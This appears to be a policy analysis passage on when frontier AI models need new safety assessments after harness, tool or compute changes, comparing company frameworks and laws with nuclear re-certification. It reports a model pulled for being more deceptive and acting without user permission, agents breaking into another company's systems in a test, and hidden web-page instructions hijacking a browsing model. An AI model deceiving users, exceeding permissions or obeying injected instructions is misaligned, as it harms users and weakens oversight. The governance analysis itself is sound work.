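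Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have measured the effect of longer running time, including on hacking tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly. On five benchmarks they compared the scores at the largest budget testers usually allow with the scores at a higher cap:

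| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Higher cap | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

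Scores on the two software benchmarks rose only a little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. Scores on the medical benchmark barely rose with a budget more than 600 times larger, so longer running time doesn't help on every task.

A larger token budget did help with hacking. On 71 tasks in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The researchers set a low bar for improvement, a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget, but even 50 million tokens were not enough to find the models' limits. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate the ability of each generation by more than the last.

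Researchers disagree about whether the harness also matters more for newer models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three harnesses on general office-style tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best harness than with the worst, or 14 points higher if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures. More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to the harness, contrary to Starace's preregistered prediction. However, the simplest harness had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

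*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports contrary evidence. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent depending on the harness, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. But the narrower range is probably due largely to the test being too easy, since a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent with a standardized harness and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

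### Testing for changes in advance

A developer can also test likely changes before release. OpenAI did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff retrained the model as an attacker might. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. Both scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below its High threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss did not reach High.

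This approach suits downloadable models, because the developer can't recall them if a later test goes badly. The conclusion still depends on the training methods and harnesses of 2025, and an attacker with better ones could get more capability out of the same model.

### Capability buffers

The other way to prepare for later changes is a capability buffer, a required gap between a model's tested ability and the threshold. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that accounts for both computing power and improvements in algorithms. It also required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months of other improvements. A model at the edge of the buffer could therefore grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still need a further 1.5-fold increase to reach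 the threshold.

Post-training improvements could use up that buffer quickly. If a new technique were worth a fivefold increase, a level that most techniques in Davidson and colleagues' review exceeded, it would leave only a factor of 1.2 before the threshold. Combined with fourfold growth, it would amount to a factor of 20, far past the threshold. The comparison is rough because a technique's effect varies by task, and the three-month limit would have prompted an assessment of some improvements earlier.

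Anthropic could not measure the buffer well enough to apply it. In a 2024 review of its own compliance that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and one round finished three days late. The company considered the added risk minimal. It replaced the buffer with more general requirements and extended the three-month interval to six months because frequent deadlines had left its teams less time for thorough testing.

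Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fixed triggers for reassessment, which were a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. It counted improvements in calendar time because Anthropic had no better measure of their effect. Testers had to leave a margin for techniques that a moderately resourced group could apply later, and informally forecast how much results would improve before the next round of testing.

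Version 3 dropped the fixed triggers in February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already dropped theirs. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase or every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The companies had a fair reason to drop these numbers, since compute is a poor measure of what a new tool or harness adds. But a fixed trigger lets outsiders check whether a company has complied. Anthropic could not have reported that it was three days late if its policy had not set a date.

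### What now triggers a new assessment

The rules that replaced the fixed triggers rely mostly on the developer's judgment. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the others already apply.

| Policy or law | What calls for a new assessment or report | Who decides | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | A "significantly more capable" model; also a report on all released models every three to six months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Required only in special cases |
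| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | A new frontier model, a major change in how people can use an existing one, or an unexpectedly large gain from a small update | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Optional |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance | Internal governance bodies | Optional |
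| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A material change in capabilities, tools, running time or use, or a serious incident; usually every six months for the most capable models | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | Usually required, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The developer | Optional, but large developers must disclose it |
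| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The developer | Optional, with oversight by a new state office |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires regular Risk Reports on the company's released models and its riskiest internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. If it concludes that a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks of misaligned behavior or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

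The policy gives no measure of "significantly". The release of a model is also what triggers a separate analysis, so a better harness for an existing model would not clearly require one, and Anthropic might not assess its effect until the next Risk Report, up to six months later. An analysis in a system card, the safety document released with a model, counts as a public analysis, so each new model can become the baseline for the next. A series of modest upgrades might therefore never trigger a separate analysis, much as small plant changes can each pass the NRC's eight criteria. The regular Risk Reports limit how long this could continue.

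Outsiders have a small guaranteed role. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information a reader would need to judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if its kind of automation has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, calls this a very high bar in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also request a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

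OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) goes further by covering changes in how OpenAI offers a model as well as changes to the model itself. Letting customers fine-tune a model or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can require a new assessment if OpenAI decides that the old one no longer reasonably applies.

The EU Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has the most specific triggers for a new assessment. Its examples of a material change include further training, access to additional tools and more computing power while the model runs. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model in the EU. The code also calls for a "safety margin" to allow for capability gains after testing and for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, but it doesn't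 specify how large the margin should be. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The EU rules are weaker on changes made by other companies. Under Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning usually uses less than 1 percent of the original training compute, so most such changes would fall far below that threshold.

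California's law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so outsiders can at least hold a company to its own definition. A new harness around an unchanged model would probably not count as a substantial modification. Since amendments in 2026, New York's law has largely followed California's.

Companies can meet several of these rules with the same work. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. The company says in it that it will keep using its separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

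### From GPT-5.6 to Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, covers three models of different sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and adapted the safeguards to each model. It judged that none reached High in AI self-improvement.

A later improvement to the harness would raise a model's cybersecurity classification only if it brought the model to Critical. A model just below High in self-improvement could cross that threshold with a much smaller gain, so OpenAI's conclusion about self-improvement depends more on whether its testers used the best harness available.

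Twenty days later, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol scored 38.3 percent and produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

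OpenAI had a commercial interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation. The finding didn't require a new safety assessment, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already used both settings. But if OpenAI had introduced these settings after the system card, the same model would have become much better at long tasks without further training. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would then have had to decide whether its July assessment still applied.

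On 18 August, less than six weeks after the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September in a post, *Path to Astra*. It also said it was strengthening safeguards at every stage of training, partly because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. An assessment just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

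Anthropic has found that a threshold can become harder to apply as models approach it. Its research threshold was once the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and in February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this. But it acknowledged that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like", and it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Version 3 of its policy, which took effect two weeks later, raised the research threshold to a much higher level of automation. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice, most recently in July, when it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

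## How far the nuclear precedent applies to AI models

The case for borrowing from nuclear regulation is that reactors and AI models are both assessed under particular conditions. A reactor's owner shows that it is safe for a certain number of years at a certain power. If either changes, the owner must revisit the analyses that depended on it, because they no longer describe the plant. An AI developer assesses a model under conditions such as the tools it had and how long it could work on a task. If one of these changes materially, the developer should revisit the results that depended on it.

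This argument requires only that nuclear and AI safety assessments both hold under stated conditions, not that AI resemble nuclear power in how it works or what harm it could do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that gives the evidence and reasoning for considering a system safe enough to use in a particular context. A developer who changes the context needs to check whether the safety case still applies.

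Much of the published criticism of nuclear analogies is about nonproliferation rather than reactor safety. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues against copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civil nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons. Kahn and Horowitz, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, call the analogy conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. Even if both objections are right, a changed model would still need new tests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, found that scholars use the comparison for several purposes that don't rely on the two technologies being similar.

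A new AI assessment may not be as conclusive as a new reactor analysis. Nuclear re-certification relies on a measurable quantity with an agreed limit, a known variable that describes the change, and a tested law relating that variable to the quantity. It also relies on a record of the original assumptions, an operator who controls the change, and a reviewer who can refuse approval. The judgments below about how far AI meets these conditions are inferences unless credited to a named source.

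### A measurable quantity with an agreed limit

US reactor owners compare the peak cladding temperature in a loss-of-coolant accident with a limit of 2,200 °F. AI developers have plenty of test scores, but each company writes its own limits, mostly in words. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) focuses on Anthropic's first policy and criticizes the lack of rigorous justification for specific numerical thresholds. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects that private companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding what is safe enough.

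OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a shared measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text or code it hasn't seen. Developers usually report its logarithm:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives these figures, which OpenAI measured on its own internal code:

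| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

*The last column is a conversion that assumes natural logarithms. "Typical" means the geometric average.*

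Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. He acknowledges that companies use different test data and that nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures and describes it as essentially a score for pretraining, the first stage of training. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI endorses perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for shared thresholds, but sets no number.

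A more serious problem with using perplexity alone to trigger reassessment is that it can miss large gains in capability. Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. The same should be true of giving it a new browser or a better harness, since neither changes the trained model.

Supporters of the nuclear comparison can answer that nuclear regulators also had to create their limits. For example, they lowered the cladding temperature limit from 2,300 °F to 2,200 °F. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* makes a similar point about weapons control, where political, legal and technical negotiation established the line between peaceful and dangerous uses.

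British safety regulation also offers a principle that needs no fixed limit for each quantity. An operator must reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this could help with extreme AI risks, where even a tiny chance of unlimited harm seems to outweigh everything else. But an operator can't judge whether a cost is disproportionate without estimating the risk. The cladding limit is based on experiments with hot, oxidized metal, whereas AI developers have little to base a risk estimate on.

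### Describing a change and predicting its effect

A renewal adds years of operation, and an uprate adds a percentage of power. From these figures, an owner can calculate quantities like neutron dose and decay heat, then use tested formulas to predict how brittle the vessel or how hot the fuel will become. Giving an AI model a browser can't be measured in a comparable unit. AI companies tried to express improvements as effective compute, but later stopped using it as a fixed trigger. They can count the tokens a model uses on a task, but the effect of a larger token budget varies greatly between tasks.

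Developers could measure the change well and still not know what it will do. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki said it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. He doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and said OpenAI may not be testing for it. An engineer's embrittlement formula may be off by tens of degrees, but it predicts a known kind of damage.

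Probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear industry uses to combine many accident sequences, doesn't fill this gap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the method assumes analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a modified version in which assessors search systematically for hazards, trace how each could lead to harm, place the risk in a band, and record their assumptions.

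This method could help a developer find what an upgrade might affect, but it is less able to show that a safety margin still holds. For example, if one band covers risks from 1 to 10 in 10,000 a year, an upgrade that triples a model's risk from 2 to 6 in 10,000 would leave it in the same band. Feakins and colleagues also expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, though they think other techniques will transfer.

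Nuclear engineers have also had to deal with changes their models didn't cover. The closest precedent for a new AI tool is probably section 50.59, the rule on plant changes, which requires operators to consider whether a change could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new kind of result. A developer can consider the same question about giving a model a browser, without having to measure the change. But the rule depends on someone recognizing the danger, and nobody did at San Onofre.

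Raising power in steps is more promising because it can reveal problems that nobody predicted. After steam dryers cracked at Quad Cities, owners of other plants paused at several power levels to check their gauges. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence. A model moves from isolated research environments to use by employees and then by the public, with a safety review before each move. Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unsafe behavior. But OpenAI also reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A plant owner would have the same problem if the gauges became less reliable as the power rose.

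### A record of the original assumptions

To renew a license, a reactor owner must find every safety calculation in the licensing basis that depended on a 40-year life. A safety case can make this search easier. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Engineers often draw them as diagrams that link each claim to the arguments and evidence behind it. When a condition changes, a reviewer can follow the links to see which claims have lost their support.

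Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of what they might contain. Feakins and colleagues find this work too narrow because it concentrates on the decision to release a model and tends to base the claim that the model is safe on tests that found nothing wrong. In other industries, such as aviation, passing tests is not enough. A safety case there runs from the start of development to decommissioning and explains how design decisions reduced the risk.

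An upgrade such as a new tool could undermine a developer's entire safety argument if that argument rests only on the model having failed to do anything dangerous in tests. Part of the argument may still hold if it also rests on dangerous material having been left out of the training data, or on limits built into the model's surroundings.

Some AI safety researchers think developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases, because safety cases may encourage bad reasoning. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for the danger that a safety case is written merely to approve what the company already wants to do. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence of risk throughout development. That is a fair description of good practice, but a company under commercial pressure may not follow it.

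On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They call for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines describe full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

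*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes a dissent report in which a different team member looks for holes in the safety case. The training team has to respond. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected training run immediately.

That provision resembles nuclear re-certification more than a promise of tests every few months does, because it connects new information to the safety argument it undermines. But the guidelines cover training, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice. To do the same for released models, a developer would have to list the tools, memory and running time that each safety conclusion assumed.

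### An operator who controls the change

Only the licensed owner can raise a reactor's power. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has similar control over the model, and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. The developer has less control over how customers use the model, because they can connect their own tools and build their own harnesses. It can restrict customers to the conditions it tested, or test a wider range in advance.

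Neither method works for an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone with a copy can retrain it, remove its refusals of dangerous requests and connect it to any tool. The developer usually won't know about these changes and can't recall the copies. A rule requiring a new assessment after each material change would have little effect, because the people making the changes may be unwilling or unable to do one.

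The most relevant nuclear practice is to analyze conditions worse than the plant is expected to meet. For example, owners assume that an accident starts at 102 percent power. OpenAI did something similar before releasing gpt-oss, when its staff retrained the model as an attacker might. But the extra 2 percent covers a limited error in measuring power, while an AI developer has to guess what techniques people will invent after release. If two such techniques were each worth a fivefold increase in training compute and their effects multiplied, the margin would have to cover a factor of 25.

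Open release lets independent researchers examine a model without the developer's permission. This helps them find dangers, but it doesn't help anyone withdraw the model afterward.

A common answer to demands for nuclear-style rigor is that companies should adopt rough safety practices early and revise them as they learn. Karnofsky (2024) takes this view in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warning that mature methods could easily take decades to develop. This is sensible for a model that the developer can still correct or withdraw. Because an open-weight model can't be withdrawn after release, its developer should require a larger margin beforehand and repeat its worst-case tests as techniques improve. A bad result after release would come too late for that model, but it could give the people who defend against misuse a warning and stop the company from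 publishing the next one.

### A reviewer who can refuse

The NRC can refuse an uprate or a renewal. At AI companies, the power to refuse a training run is mostly internal. According to 卜, each of the senior leaders who review a safety case under OpenAI's training guidelines can veto the training run. These leaders include the chief scientist, the head of safety, and a research head or vice president.

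OpenAI has shown that an internal review can block a release. In September it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes pushed ahead without asking the user's permission. According to Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, chief executive Sam Altman treated this as a normal business decision about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. Refusing to release a model that customers wanted would be a harder test. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, which is better evidence of independence from commercial pressure because the company says the pause materially hurt its competitive position.

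Outside reviewers are gaining access to AI companies, but they don't yet have the power to refuse approval of a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also proposed international technical standards, but doesn't intend them as a system for licensing or approving models. Mowshowitz writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027.

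Khlaaf argued in Time's *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* that companies which compare AI to nuclear hazards must be "willing to take the analogy to completion" and accept nuclear safety methods. Skeptics can reply that a regulator needs standards to judge an application against, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Even without them, an outside reviewer could refuse approval to a company that failed to test a new tool or ignored its own results. The power to refuse matters even when reviewers rarely use it, because it gives reactor owners a reason to change their applications when reviewers question them.

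### Adding a browser and a memory

Suppose a developer tests a model without internet access and starts every test with a blank conversation. The model scores below the developer's thresholds for biological weapons and hacking, and it refuses nearly all dangerous requests. Six months after release, the developer adds a web browser and a memory that carries over between conversations, without changing the model's weights.

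Some existing rules would probably cover this upgrade. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety reports under the EU rules if new integrations increase risk. The developer still has to work out which earlier results to reopen. The example is hypothetical, and the following list is an inference from the nuclear method:

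| Original assumption | Why it no longer holds | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The model has only the knowledge it gained in training and what the user supplies | It can look up new research and software flaws | Biology and hacking tests with web access |
| Instructions come only from the developer and the user | A web page can contain hidden instructions | Attacks through web pages and search results |
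| The model's actions stay inside the test environment | It can submit forms, send data and use outside services | Tests of whether it stays within its assigned task |
| Each conversation starts afresh | It can pursue a task for weeks, or store a harmful instruction | Long tasks across many sessions |
| A monitor can see the whole task in one conversation | A user can split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts | Monitoring tests that span several sessions |

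A developer that gives a model a browser and a memory should test the two together as well as separately. Suppose the model completes 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks with neither, 30 percent with the browser and 24 percent with the memory. Adding the two gains would give an estimate of 34 percent with both, but the true figure could be 50 percent, because the model can save what it finds online and build on it later. Nuclear experts had the same worry about combining power uprates with longer plant lives.

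Failure rates that look negligible in a test can also matter in use. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, and the model obeys 1 percent of the hidden instructions it reads. That is one failure per million pages. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day and it reads 50 pages for each, it will obey about 500 hidden instructions a day. If it saves each of them in memory, and each affects 20 later tasks before someone removes it, they will affect about 10,000 tasks a day.

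Problems with memory may take time to appear. At Quad Cities, the first steam dryer failure appeared almost three months after the power tests. A test that begins with an empty memory would miss faults that develop as the memory fills, so testers should include accounts with months of realistic history. The developer could also introduce the upgrade in steps, first letting the browser read approved sites and only later submit forms.

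Several earlier results would still be useful:

- Scores without tools remain valid for customers who turn the browser and memory off, as long as nothing else has changed.
- Findings about the training data still hold because the developer hasn't retrained the model.
- The assessment of security against theft of the weights still holds if the browser can't reach the systems that store them.
- A finding that the model had already reached a danger threshold still holds, because the added tools don't remove that ability.

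A finding that the model was *below* a threshold may no longer hold, because the browser or memory may supply what the model lacked. The developer should re-examine those findings first, starting with the ones closest to the threshold. A reviewer of this upgrade should concentrate on the tests the developer chose not to repeat, just as NRC staff checking the scope of a renewal should concentrate on what the applicant left out.
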